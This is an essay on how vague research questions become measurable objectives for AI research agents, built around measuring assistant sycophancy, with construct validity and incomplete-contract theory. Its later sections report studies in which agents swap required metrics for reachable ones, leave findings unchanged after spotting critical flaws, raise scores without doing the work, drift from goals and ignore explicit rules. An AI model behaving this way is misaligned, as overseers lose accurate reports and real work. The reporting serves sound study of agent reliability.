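# Turning Vague Research Questions into Objectives That AI Agents Can Carry Out and Check

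## What it takes to make a research question checkable

A research agent is an AI system that plans and runs experiments or proofs over many steps without a person directing each one. Such agents now train models, test them and revise their methods for days at a time. They work toward an objective, written beforehand, that specifies a quantity to measure, a result that counts as success, and limits on how to get there. Problem formulation means turning a loosely worded research question into such an objective. Scientists have always done this when designing experiments, often in their heads and partly as they went along, but they have to write the objective down before handing the experiments to an agent.

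A company that runs a chat assistant might ask, "Does our assistant give in too easily when users push back?" Researchers call this behavior sycophancy. The question can be read in at least three ways, which would lead to different answers.

On the plainest reading, the assistant gives in whenever it drops its first answer after the user objects. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) has a formula for this, the capitulation rate. It compares the assistant's verdict before the objection with its verdict afterwards:

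$$\text{capitulation rate} = \frac{\text{trials in which the two verdicts differ}}{\text{all trials}}$$

An assistant that corrects a mistake scores as badly here as one that caves.

A stricter reading counts only the harm, meaning answers that were right and became wrong. For this the same paper has a sycophantic capitulation rate:

$$\text{sycophantic capitulation rate} = \frac{\text{trials with a right first verdict and a wrong second one}}{\text{all trials}}$$

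Even this formula involves a choice about which trials to count. It divides by all trials, including those where the first answer was already wrong. If an assistant's first answer is right in half the trials, and it then changes a fifth of those right answers to wrong ones, it scores 10% by the formula but 20% if the researcher divides only by the trials where the first answer was right.

The question can also depend on what the user offered, because an assistant should hold its position when the user merely insists and revise it when the user gives a real reason. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) therefore measure both yielding to unsupported pressure, which should be rare, and updating on genuine evidence, which should be common. In *SycoBench-600*, Sinha makes a slightly different distinction by testing whether the assistant accepts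 correct suggestions while resisting incorrect ones.

The same data can support opposite conclusions depending on how a research question is read. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) tested how ChatGPT-4o, Claude-Sonnet and Gemini-1.5-Pro responded to rebuttals on mathematical and medical questions. The models changed their answers in 58.19% of cases, from wrong to right in 43.52% and from right to wrong in 14.66%. Gemini changed its answer most often, in 62.47% of cases, so it was the worst of the three if any change counts against a model. But it was the best if only changes from right to wrong count, because it made those in 9.25% of cases, the lowest rate of the three, compared with 18.31% for Claude-Sonnet.

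Those models are out of date, but the split persists in newer ones. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested eleven frontier models, six of them on arithmetic with known answers. Under most kinds of civil pushback, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reworked the sum. The share of its replies with visible calculation rose from 15% to between 70% and 91%, and the great majority of those replies ended up correct. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly switched without showing any new work, and when the user voiced a contrary opinion, it abandoned right answers more readily than wrong ones. A single rate of changed answers doesn't distinguish reworking the sum from switching without new work.

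### The basic terms

The company cares about how far its assistant defers to people who have given it no good reason to change its mind, which nobody can observe directly. A *construct* is something like this that a researcher cares about but can infer only from observable signs. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for the construct, such as the share of right answers the assistant abandons after an objection. *Operationalization* means turning the construct into a procedure that measures it. Green (1992), in *Of Immortal Mythological Beasts*, describes how psychology students learn that they cannot measure anger, so they measure loudness of voice or blood pressure instead.

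*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) describes a typical procedure for measuring sycophancy. The researchers randomly draw 500 questions from a collection of mathematics problems and 500 from a medical collection, and record the tested model's first answers. A second model, GPT-5.4 mini, classifies these as correct, incorrect or erroneous. The tested model then receives a rebuttal and replies, and the second model judges the reply. The score is the rate at which correct answers became incorrect. This score depends on someone's choice of subjects, rebuttals and judge. Whether it actually measures sycophancy is a separate problem, which methodologists call construct validity.

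The second model in that procedure is the *evaluator*, the term for whatever scores the work. An evaluator can also be a program, a proof checker or a test suite. A *success criterion* is the result, fixed before the run, at which the objective counts as met. "Too easily" is not a criterion until someone says how often is too often, for example by allowing the assistant to lose at most two right answers in a hundred. The *objective* is everything the person tells the agent to achieve, including the measure, the success criteria and the limits.

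A *trivial solution* meets the stated criteria without doing what the researcher wanted. If the criterion counts only right answers lost, an assistant that never changes its mind gets a perfect score of zero, and so does one whose first answers are always wrong, since it has no right answers to lose. Stubbornness is a real risk in practice. Ma and colleagues tested representative remedies for sycophancy, some applied in training and some while the model was answering, and found that reducing unsupported yielding often reduced legitimate updating as well. Their analysis of the models' internals suggests that this happens because the two behaviors depend on overlapping neurons and attention heads, though the amount of overlap varies with the model and the task.

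In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues call a research problem *outcome-gradable* when its results can be scored without judging how the agent reached them. "Bring the rate of lost answers below 2%" is outcome-gradable, because the rate can be measured without knowing which training method produced it. "Explain why the assistant gives in" is not, at least in that form, because someone would have to read the explanation and decide whether it holds.

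### Hadamard, Simon and Bridgman

Three older traditions address what makes a problem definite enough to work on. The strictest comes from mathematics, where Jacques Hadamard set three conditions for a well-posed problem in 1902: a solution exists, it is unique, and it changes continuously with the data, so that a small error in the inputs does not greatly change the answer. Predicting how heat spreads from a known starting state is a standard example.

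All three conditions have rough counterparts in research. No number of transcripts can settle the company's question until "too easily" has a threshold, so in that sense an answer does not exist. Uniqueness fails because the three readings give different answers. The counterpart of continuity is robustness, meaning that a conclusion about the assistant should survive a small change in how the tester words the objection or collects the reply. Huang and Zhang compared free replies with yes/no questions and lettered choices, and found that results were more robust for some kinds of pushback than others. The models' ranking stayed much the same across formats when the user stated an opposing opinion, with average correlations between 0.78 and 0.93. The correlations fell to between 0.30 and 0.63 when the user disputed the answer without proposing another.

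Hadamard's conditions, however, apply to problems already written as mathematics, and they don't help anyone write a problem that way. They are also too strict for most of what agents do. A search for a better training method may have many equally good answers, and optimization problems generally fail the continuity condition because a slight change in the target can move the best solution a long way. A weaker sense of *well-posed* works better for research questions. In this sense, a question is well-posed when the person asking it has settled what would count as an answer and how to recognize one.

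Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, listed six marks of a well-structured problem in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973). The first is a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution and a mechanical way of applying it. The next three require that the solver can represent every state from start to goal, the available moves, and whatever it may learn along the way. The fifth is an accurate account of how actions affect the outside world, and the sixth is that the work requires only a practical amount of computation.

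Simon then argued that hardly any problem meets the list. In chess the "best move" is well defined in principle, but a program must settle for maximizing an approximate evaluation of the position, which is a proxy in the terms used here, and the highest-scoring move can be far from the winning one. Designing a house is even further from meeting the list. The client has mentioned a family size and a budget, and most of the requirements emerge only during the work. For example, the architect considers the lowest outdoor temperature when choosing a heating system, and heat loss when choosing the walls. At any moment the architect is solving a fairly definite subproblem, but the project as a whole stays open. Simon concluded that problems become well structured only when someone prepares them for a solver.

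Simon's first mark of a well-structured problem, a criterion and a mechanical way to apply it, carries over to research agents almost unchanged, because an evaluator provides both. His account of the architect fits less well. Simon saw no sharp boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems, and he expected machines to handle ill-structured ones by alternating between solving and recalling new requirements. The architect can add a requirement halfway through and test the design against it. An agent scored by a fixed evaluator may well notice a missing requirement, but noticing it does not change the score.

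The idea behind operationalization comes from the physicist Percy Bridgman. He began with length, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009). People measure a room with a ruler, the distance to the moon by timing light, and the distance to a far star by a long chain of inference. Bridgman wrote in 1927 that a concept is "nothing more than a set of operations", so these are strictly three concepts. They may share a name only if the methods give results that agree wherever more than one applies.

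The standard objection is that a concept is more than any single way of measuring it. If a procedure defined the concept, the procedure would be valid by definition, and it would make no sense to ask whether it was valid. The philosopher Carl Hempel added that science would end up with endless concepts of length and temperature, one for each procedure. Bridgman conceded in 1938 that his phrase went too far when taken out of context, and later psychologists kept operational definitions as provisional tools.

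Bridgman's demand for a spelled-out procedure applies to research questions too, and so does his test of agreement. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) points out that Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model in SycEval and the least sycophantic in ELEPHANT, a benchmark of how far models flatter a user's self-image when giving advice. Of the 106 experts surveyed for the paper, 94.3% called sycophancy a significant problem, but they disagreed about which behaviors qualify. The two benchmarks set such different tasks that their disagreement is perhaps unsurprising. Huang and Zhang's test is cleaner because they kept the same ten models and 240 moral vignettes and varied only what the user said. Models' susceptibility to a stated opinion and to a bare challenge had an average rank correlation of −0.01. By Bridgman's standard those are two different quantities,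 so a company should decide which one it means.

In this case, the concept is not the same as the procedure used to measure it. If "giving in too easily" meant only the rate of lost answers, an assistant that never changes its mind, even when it is wrong, would have solved the company's problem.

### The parts of an objective

An objective ready for an agent has seven parts. The table fills them in for the job of training the assistant to do better, which would follow a "yes" to the company's question. The figures are illustrative.

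| Part | What it settles | For the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What someone wants to learn or fix | How can training stop the assistant from dropping right answers when a user merely insists? |
| Measure | The quantity, and the procedure that yields it | Share of right answers lost after an objection without evidence, minus the share lost when the tester asks again with no objection |
| Success criterion | The result that counts as success | At most 2% lost, and at least 90% of wrong answers corrected when the user gives a valid reason |
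| Limits | What must not get worse, and which methods are off limits | First-answer accuracy may fall by one point at most; no training on the test questions |
| What the agent may change | The material open to it | Training data and training method, but neither the judge nor the test |
| Budget | Time, computing power and money | 50 training runs of equal length |
| Stopping rule | When the work ends | The criterion holds on two fresh samples of questions, or the budget runs out |

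The subtraction in the second row follows Huang and Zhang, who replayed each conversation without the user's objection. Models sometimes change an answer just because someone asks twice. Claude Haiku 4.5 did this up to 26% of the time on the longer arithmetic problems, and without the comparison a tester would attribute those changes to pressure.

In 2026 Anthropic gave its model Claude objectives of this kind for ten alignment failures, including sycophancy. The measure was the percentage of the "safety gap" closed, meaning how far a method moved a model from its starting score toward a perfect one, typically over three to five public benchmarks. Methods that hurt the model's general capabilities did not count, and Claude could not train the model being tested to copy Claude's own aligned behavior. A monitoring agent read every proposed method before it ran. The researchers also held out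 some evaluations, which Claude never saw while it worked. Claude closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure, and its best methods also worked on the held-out evaluations. Anthropic acknowledged that it had checked only a predetermined set of capabilities, so an accepted method could have damaged others.

### The loop

Once a research agent has an objective, it repeats four steps. It proposes a change, such as a new way of selecting training examples, runs the experiment, and submits the result to the evaluator for a score. If the score beats the best so far, the agent keeps the change and builds on it; otherwise, it discards the change. Every run needs the same budget for the scores to be comparable, because a method that trained for longer might score better for that reason alone.

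Wen and colleagues ran nine such agents in parallel on the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model's labels to learn from. Each agent worked in its own isolated computing environment and shared findings with the others through a forum. The researchers removed the true labels from those environments, so an agent had to send its predictions to a remote evaluator and got back one number, the performance gap recovered:

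$$PGR = \frac{\text{trained student} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{student trained on true labels} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

A score of 0 means the student did no better than its weak teacher, and a score of 1 means it did as well as if it had been trained on correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23 on a dataset of chat preferences. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000.

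In this loop the score alone determines what survives, and the agent never has to return to the question behind it. This makes the loop fast but also exposes it to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people use it as a target. The best method also worked on new mathematics and coding datasets. But when Wen and colleagues adapted another high-scoring method to Anthropic's production training, it gained half a point, which was within the noise. They suspected that their adaptation was at fault, but also observed that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models they work with. They think the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and executing ideas to designing evaluations, which means finding measures that agents can optimize without overfitting.

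## Why underspecified research goals resist automation

An agent that works by proposing, testing and keeping changes must be able to compare its latest attempt with the best so far. A score makes that comparison trivial. A goal is *underspecified* when it leaves open choices that change the answer, and those choices often include how to judge which of two attempts is better.

Suppose a company asks an agent to make its assistant "less of a pushover", and the agent finds two promising training methods. With the first, the assistant loses 2% of its right answers under pressure and corrects 60% of its wrong ones when the user gives a good reason. With the second, it loses 6% and corrects 90%. If the original assistant lost 20% and corrected 50%, both methods are improvements, so even a vague goal rules some things out. But it doesn't settle which method the agent should build on. For that,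 the agent needs an exchange rate between the two kinds of error, which it could write as a weight λ:

$$\text{score} = \text{percentage of wrong answers corrected} - \lambda \times \text{percentage of right answers lost}$$

The first method scores 60 − 2λ and the second 90 − 6λ, so the first scores higher if the weight λ is above 7.5 and the second scores higher if it is below. The company never mentioned a weight, so an agent working unattended has to choose one, either explicitly by writing the number down or implicitly by picking the method that looks better.

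The choice of λ matters more in a long search than in a single decision, because each round builds on the last winner. After fifty rounds, a high λ may have produced a stubborn assistant, and a low λ a pliable one. The agent drops training methods that score low, but if λ is wrong, the wrong methods score high. The agent can't detect this from the scores, because it used the same λ to compute all of them. The correction has to come from outside the loop, for example from a colleague who reads the transcripts.

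### Incomplete contracts

The company could try to state the weight in advance, but people often don't know how much of one goal they would give up for another until they see a case. A supervisor may recognize at once which of two transcripts shows the assistant giving in, without having a rule for telling them apart. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called this kind of knowledge tacit. A doctoral student picks some of it up by working alongside the supervisor, but an agent that receives only a written objective does not.

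Economists have studied a similar problem in contracts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare an AI system's reward function with a complete contingent contract, which would set the agent's reward for every action in every possible state of the world. Such contracts are normally impossible to write. Even a simple agreement to deliver a hundred pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 leaves out terms that both sides take for granted, such as the buyer not having to pay for rotten peas.

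Contracts have gaps for several reasons. The people drafting them fail to think of every circumstance, or decide that thinking further isn't worth the effort. Some terms would cost too much to enforce, and others depend on things that no court could observe or verify. Many research goals have this last problem. For example, no program can verify that a finding is surprising, even though "Find something surprising about how the assistant handles pushback" may be a sensible request between colleagues.

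Contracts between people work despite their gaps because law and custom supply the missing terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and that researchers should work on AI systems that can draw on the same background. They were writing about reinforcement learning systems that had no information beyond their reward. Today's language models have learned much about law and custom from text, and could presumably infer an obvious unstated term, such as that peas should not be rotten when delivered. It is harder for them to guess what a particular research group would accept as a good answer, because much of that was never written down.

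### Three favorable conditions

If gaps in a research goal are unavoidable, agents should do best where those gaps matter least. Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio (2026), in *pAI/MSc*, name three conditions behind many recent successes: a bounded domain, short evaluation loops and automatic objectives. Their example is autoresearch, a program in which an agent edits a single training file, each run lasts at most five minutes, and the score measures how well the resulting model predicts text.

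All three conditions hold less well in most academic research. Someone working on the theory of machine learning can change the definitions, the assumptions or the question itself, so the domain has no clear boundary. The importance of a result may emerge only years later, as with the "sleeping beauties" that other scientists ignore for a long time and then rediscover. No single number available in the short term measures novelty, correctness and lasting value. Parts of the work can be checked, such as one step of a proof, but Abdelmoneum and colleagues argue that no automatic reward can yet reliably score the value of the whole.

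The conditions probably don't matter equally. Wen and colleagues' agents for weak-to-strong training worked in a much wider domain than one file, devising their own methods over five days, but they still had an automatic objective and did very well.

Abdelmoneum and colleagues built pAI/MSc to turn a researcher's hypothesis into a draft paper with at most ten human interventions. They say ordinary agents need about a thousand prompts to do this. The researcher still supplies the idea and is responsible for its novelty and correctness. Early versions often kept working long after the main results were in place, producing text that added little scientific value and sometimes made the paper worse. In effect, the system had no way to detect that a new draft was no better than the last. The developers added limits on iteration and points at which the system stops and asks for direction. They report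 that these changes lowered cost and improved reliability, based on their experience building the system rather than a controlled comparison.

### AutoResearchEval

In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined what agents do when they have to supply more of the judgment themselves. Their benchmark, AutoResearchEval, turns published papers into research tasks. They started with 5,878 papers from nine scientific fields, removed those that required a wet lab or private data and those that needed only a single lookup, and wrote 100 tasks in seven of the fields. Each task describes what earlier work had established and left unresolved, but withholds the paper's findings.

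Seventy of the tasks are open-ended. For each, the original paper gives a human answer, but nothing in the agent's environment indicates whether the agent is getting closer. The other thirty have an explicit target, such as the best published score on a computable measure.

The researchers tested eight combinations of a model and a harness, the software that gives a model its tools and files. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, ran in Claude Code, while GPT-5 mini ran in Codex and Gemini 3.5 Flash in Gemini CLI. Each combination attempted every task once, from planning to reviewing its own report. This produced 800 trajectories (complete records of a run), averaging 92 steps each.

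Experts read full trajectories and grouped the failures into 45 patterns. Three of them then labeled a sample of 50 trajectories, refining the definitions over five rounds until their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.85, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An AI judge labeled all 800 trajectories. It could open the agent's data and logs and run code, and it had to tie each failure to evidence such as a log line or an exact number. On the 50 trajectories, its agreement with the experts was 0.75 for individual patterns and 0.83 for four broad causes. A model given only the transcript in a single call reached 0.53 and 0.62.

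The judge is therefore reasonably good, and access to the files appears to matter. However, the experts had refined the categories on the same 50 trajectories, so agreement on new ones could be lower. Fei and colleagues also don't report agreement for each pattern, so the rate for any single pattern is less certain than the average suggests.

The judge found 12,712 failures, or about 16 per run. Several of the common ones occurred during planning. In 68.1% of runs, the agent replaced the required metric with one it could reach. In 52.5%, it claimed that an experiment tested a hypothesis when it did not, and in 44.6% it set an unreachable condition for disproof. The comparison argument predicts the metric swap, because an agent without a usable metric makes one that suits it.

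Agents also left their own bad choices uncorrected. The most frequent pattern, found in 82.5% of runs, was that the agent identified a critical flaw during self-review but reported its conclusion unchanged. One agent compared a simple, interpretable model for forecasting a building's heating and cooling load with a neural network, and found the simple model 22.4% better. But the neural network had barely trained, and explained under 8% of the variance when the agent noted that more than 60% was typical. The agent wrote in its review that the headline finding was "uninterpretable", but still left the 22.4% figure at the top of the abstract.

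Another of the 45 patterns is *goal drift*, in which the agent's aim shifts during a run. Fei and colleagues class it as a failure that spans stages because it isn't confined to planning or any other single step. So a clear objective at the start is not enough if the agent gradually stops working toward it.

These rates pool open-ended and targeted tasks, so they do not show that vagueness caused the failures. Fei and colleagues deliberately do not compare the two sets, because they differ in field and in the kind of contribution they call for. For instance, every task about finding a mechanism or overturning a consensus is open-ended.

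Explicit targets caused other difficulties. Some agents raised the score without doing the work, and even an honest agent could misjudge what to work on. One task scored agents on their average improvement over a reference method across six problems in recovering physical parameters from data. By the fourth attempt, the agent was ahead of the reference on four problems but had a score of −12.1 on another, which it correctly identified in its log as having the largest effect on the average. After one failed attempt to fix that problem, the agent returned to one where it already beat the reference and raised that score from 0.38 to 0.79. The average rose from −2.03 to −1.96. Recovering a tenth of the deficit on the worst problem would have raised the average nearly three times as much.

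Fei and colleagues trace most of the failures to the lack of a "metacognitive loop", meaning that the agents don't check their results, act on what they find, and ask whether the method was sound. They attribute this to the models rather than the harnesses because the same patterns recur across all eight model-harness combinations. But each model they list ran in only one harness, so the design can't really separate the effects of the two. They also leave open whether a better harness could compensate.

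### Is the gap growing?

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) was a smaller study that tested open-ended research more directly. The researchers gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, with six days and $3,000 of model credits for each. The papers' authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission and gave overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

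The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed directions much like those the original authors had taken, but they struggled to decide what would count as an adequate answer. They rejected their own hypotheses based on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets, and presented weak negative results as findings. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model credits unspent. They also ignored explicit rules on paper length and on how long to explore, which Kirgis and colleagues call instruction drift. Repeating one question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex produced nearly all the same failures.

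Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI system's work. They might also have favored their own approach to the question. But the agents' own AI reviewers never recommended acceptance either, and they raised many of the same objections.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan cite these rejections when they describe a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. The contrast between the rejected papers and the successes on scored problems supports a gap, but it is less clear that the gap is growing, because showing that would take comparable measurements at different times. All three helped write the study they cite, and they plan to repeat such evaluations with newer models. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think human and organizational change will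 limit the pace of AI's effects, and they want better evidence on whether AI can automate AI research.

OpenAI has published figures over time, though they sort tasks differently. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete, without human help, the work that OpenAI's researchers give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded an estimated 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

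These figures group tasks by length and type of work, not by how clearly the researcher stated them, so they don't show that vagueness explains the failures. Serving code is arguably relatively easy to specify, since it has to return the right outputs quickly. OpenAI also cautioned that its researchers may have changed what they delegate. If they learned which tasks suit an agent, part of the rise comes from choosing tasks better.

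Other evidence from the companies is mixed. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers still criticized the agents' research judgment. Of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, the researchers credited humans, but they said the company's Codex agent had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic estimates that the share of its AI research and development led by Claude grew from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude counts as leading a task if it does most of the work from a broad prompt while a person supervises. The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. If it is roughly right, agents can already do a lot with a loosely worded request when someone is there to redirect them.

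### People start from vague goals too

Scientists rarely begin with a precise objective, and many succeed anyway. They start with a hunch, run a quick experiment, find that they asked the wrong question and ask a better one. Similarly, the architect in Simon's example discovers most of the client's requirements while designing the house.

Contract economics gives a reason to start with a vague goal. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe planned renegotiation, in which both sides leave a contract incomplete because they expect to know more later. A company that has never read its assistant's transcripts would be unwise to fix λ on the first day. It could do better by letting an agent explore first and choosing λ after looking at the results.

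So research can start from a vague goal, but someone still has to revise it. That means comparing two questions rather than two methods, and no score shows which question is better. People rely on tacit knowledge, colleagues' reactions and a sense of what their field would find interesting. They get it wrong fairly often, and the projects that never recovered from a vague start are easy to forget.

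The two agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied had days to work, plenty of unspent budget and ample criticism from dozens of reviews. But they mostly responded to the reviews by adding caveats to their existing findings, and neither fundamentally changed its approach after the first ten hours.

Fei and colleagues suggest that a harness could fix part of this by blocking a report until the agent changes either the flawed result or the claim based on it. That wouldn't help an agent that never considered a second hypothesis, because the record would contain nothing to check the first one against. Whether models can learn to repair a vague goal themselves is a separate question. For now, pAI/MSc pauses for human direction, a simple form of planned renegotiation that keeps the judgment with someone who can say what the original request left out.

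## Choosing a measure that stands for what you care about

The first thing missing from the company's request is a measure, because nobody can set a target for a quantity they haven't chosen. It could start with a simple count. Testers put 500 questions with known answers to the assistant, which gets 400 right. After each right answer, the tester objects without offering any evidence ("I'm fairly sure that's wrong"), and the assistant abandons 120 of the 400. "Giving in" then means the share of initially correct answers that the assistant abandons:

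$$\frac{120}{400} = 30\%$$

A program can compute this count, but it ignores the 100 questions that the assistant got wrong, where the user is right to object. The company therefore also needs to measure the share of those wrong answers that the assistant corrects. The answer key may also contain mistakes, in which case the count treats some genuine corrections as losses.

The count covers only questions with a known answer, so it leaves out pushback on questions without one, such as whether to take a job or whether a short story works. An assistant also counts as holding firm if it keeps its answer but hedges so much that the answer is useless.

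The denominator causes a subtler problem because it depends on the assistant's ability. Suppose training raises the number of right first answers from 400 to 440. The assistant now abandons 100 of the original 400 instead of 120, but it also abandons 32 of the 40 new ones, which are on harder questions where it was less sure. That makes 132 out of 440, which is 30% again, so the score doesn't show the improvement. The company can avoid this by comparing two versions only on questions that both got right the first time.

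### Construct validity

Even a correctly computed 30% might reflect something other than giving in, such as a habit of changing answers at random. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a measure supports claims about the construct behind it. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea in 1955. A college can check an entrance exam against students' later grades, but nobody has a record of people's true anxiety to check an anxiety test against. Cronbach and Meehl proposed writing down a theory of how the construct relates to observable things and testing whether the scores fit the theory's predictions. If they don't, either the test or the theory is wrong, and the researcher has to work out which.

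Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske argued in 1959 that a measure should agree with other measures of the same construct (convergent validity) and differ from measures of other constructs (discriminant validity). They recommended measuring several traits by several methods, since two questionnaires may agree simply because both are questionnaires. The same trait measured in two ways should correlate more strongly than two traits measured in the same way. Huang and Zhang found that yielding to a stated opinion is almost unrelated to yielding to a bare challenge, so if both are supposed to measure sycophancy, they lack convergent validity.

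The simplest mathematical version is the latent factor model, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). In its basic form, the score of model *i* on test *j* is

$$x_{ij} = a_j\,\theta_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here θ is how much of the construct the model has, *a* is how strongly the test reflects it, and ε is everything else that affects the score. Tests of the same construct share θ, so their scores should rise and fall together. Validity matters for research agents because an agent can raise *x* by changing either θ or ε, and you can't tell which from the score alone.

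*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) brought these ideas into computing. It distinguishes reliability, meaning that repeated measurements give similar results, from validity, which it divides into seven components. The table applies these to the assistant.

| Component | What it requires | Check on the 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Face | The measure looks plausible | Ask colleagues whether abandoned right answers are what they mean by giving in |
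| Content | It covers every relevant part of the construct | Advice and matters of taste are missing |
| Convergent | It agrees with other measures of the construct | Compare it with people's ratings of real transcripts |
| Discriminant | It doesn't pick up other constructs | Ask again without objecting, and count how many answers change anyway |
| Predictive | It predicts related outcomes | See whether versions with lower rates draw fewer complaints about reversed answers |
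| Hypothesis | It supports what people already know about the construct | Check that more insistent users win more often |
| Consequential | Using it has acceptable effects | Look for stubbornness after training on it |

No measure passes all seven perfectly. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on using language models as judges, describes construct validity as a matter of degree that depends on context. For example, the lost-answer rate might be good enough as a measure for a mathematics tutor but poor for an assistant that gives personal advice.

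A measure can be very predictable and still be the wrong one. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) describes a widely used healthcare algorithm that predicted patients' spending as a proxy for their health needs. Its cost predictions appeared well calibrated for both Black and White patients. But at the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients. Predicting spending more accurately would not have fixed this, because spending reflected need differently in the two groups.

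### Experts disagree about the same question

Competent people often turn one question into different analyses. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues gave the same data to 29 teams, with 61 analysts in total, and asked whether soccer referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The data covered 2,053 players in the top men's leagues of England, Germany, France and Spain, and recorded how many red cards each player had received from each of 3,147 referees. Two raters had scored players' skin tone from photographs where these were available.

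The teams' estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, where 1 means no difference. The median was 1.31, meaning the odds of a red card were 31% higher for players with the darkest skin than for those with the lightest. Twenty teams (69%) found a statistically significant positive effect, and the other nine found no significant relationship. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables, such as a player's position or league. The analysts' prior beliefs, their expertise, and other teams' ratings of their work each explained little of the variation in estimates.

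The organizers had already chosen the outcome and the skin-tone scale, so the teams disagreed mainly about how to analyze the data. They would probably have disagreed more if they had also had to choose what to measure.

Several groups have since repeated this kind of study with AI agents as the analysts. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) revisited the red-card question and scored each report's conclusion from 0 to 100, counting anything above 50 as a "yes". 76% of the human analyses and 86% of the agents' counted as "yes". The agents' scores clustered around 40 and 70, while the human scores were spread more evenly.

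The red-card data is a weak test of agents, though, because the published answer is probably in their training data. In pilot runs for *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) found that some agents recalled published findings instead of analyzing the data. They therefore added two less familiar datasets, on AI-assisted programming and on television news, and had an AI auditor check every run. Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 passed. Bertran and colleagues had specified the exact quantity to estimate in advance, but on the television question even the runs that passed gave effects in opposite directions.

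They also varied the instructions, telling some agents to be skeptical and others to find support for the hypothesis by almost any means. The share that judged the hypothesis supported differed between these groups by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. The audit narrowed this gap but didn't close it. Simply describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made only a modest difference.

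Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, come closest to isolating the effect of the choice of measure. They gave 150 Claude Code agents ten years of trading data for a fund that tracks the S&P 500 and asked, among other things, whether trading volume had grown. Agents that measured volume in dollars found growth of 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found a decline of 4.6% a year. Both measures are standard, and they can diverge because the fund's price rose over the decade. This choice explained 95% of the variation between agents. For the quoted spread, which is less ambiguous, the median result was a decline of 6.2% a year, both for these agents and for a second group running OpenAI's Codex.

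Agreement between agents is not good evidence that they chose well. Thirty-four of the 35 Codex agents counted shares, but only 60 of the 150 Claude agents did, so a researcher who used only Codex would have seen almost every agent conclude that volume had fallen. Written reviews by other AI agents did not reduce the spread. When Gao and Xiao then showed the Claude agents the five top-rated reports, 87% of those using dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those using shares switched to dollars. The agents seem to have been copying the reports rather than reconsidering their choice of measure.

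Even when the measure is fixed, an agent can choose its conclusion. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026), Claude Code and Codex each made twenty attempts to answer whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 human teams had studied. When the researchers told the agents to favor results that supported the hypothesis, Claude Code's estimates hardly changed, but the share of runs in which it declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%, mostly because it left out the rule that linked estimates to a verdict.

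An expert working alongside the agent may not correct its choice of measure. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, had 50 analysts evaluate a program for farmers with an AI coding agent. For each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favor. The analysts did not know this, and chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, explains that one decision was whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost. Zhang and Coston report that 92% followed the agent on this outcome measure. A coin flip therefore largely decided what these analysts measured, although they weren't making mistakes, since both options were defensible. When they later justified their choices, only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

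The agent's preference can also be wrong for the purpose. Zhang and Coston asked language models to write code for prediction tasks, such as estimating a child's risk of harm if a child-welfare agency does not step in. Historical records include both children who received services and children who did not. A predictive model trained on all the records can rate a child as low-risk because services helped similar children in the past. One remedy, under suitable assumptions, is to train only on cases where the agency did not step in.

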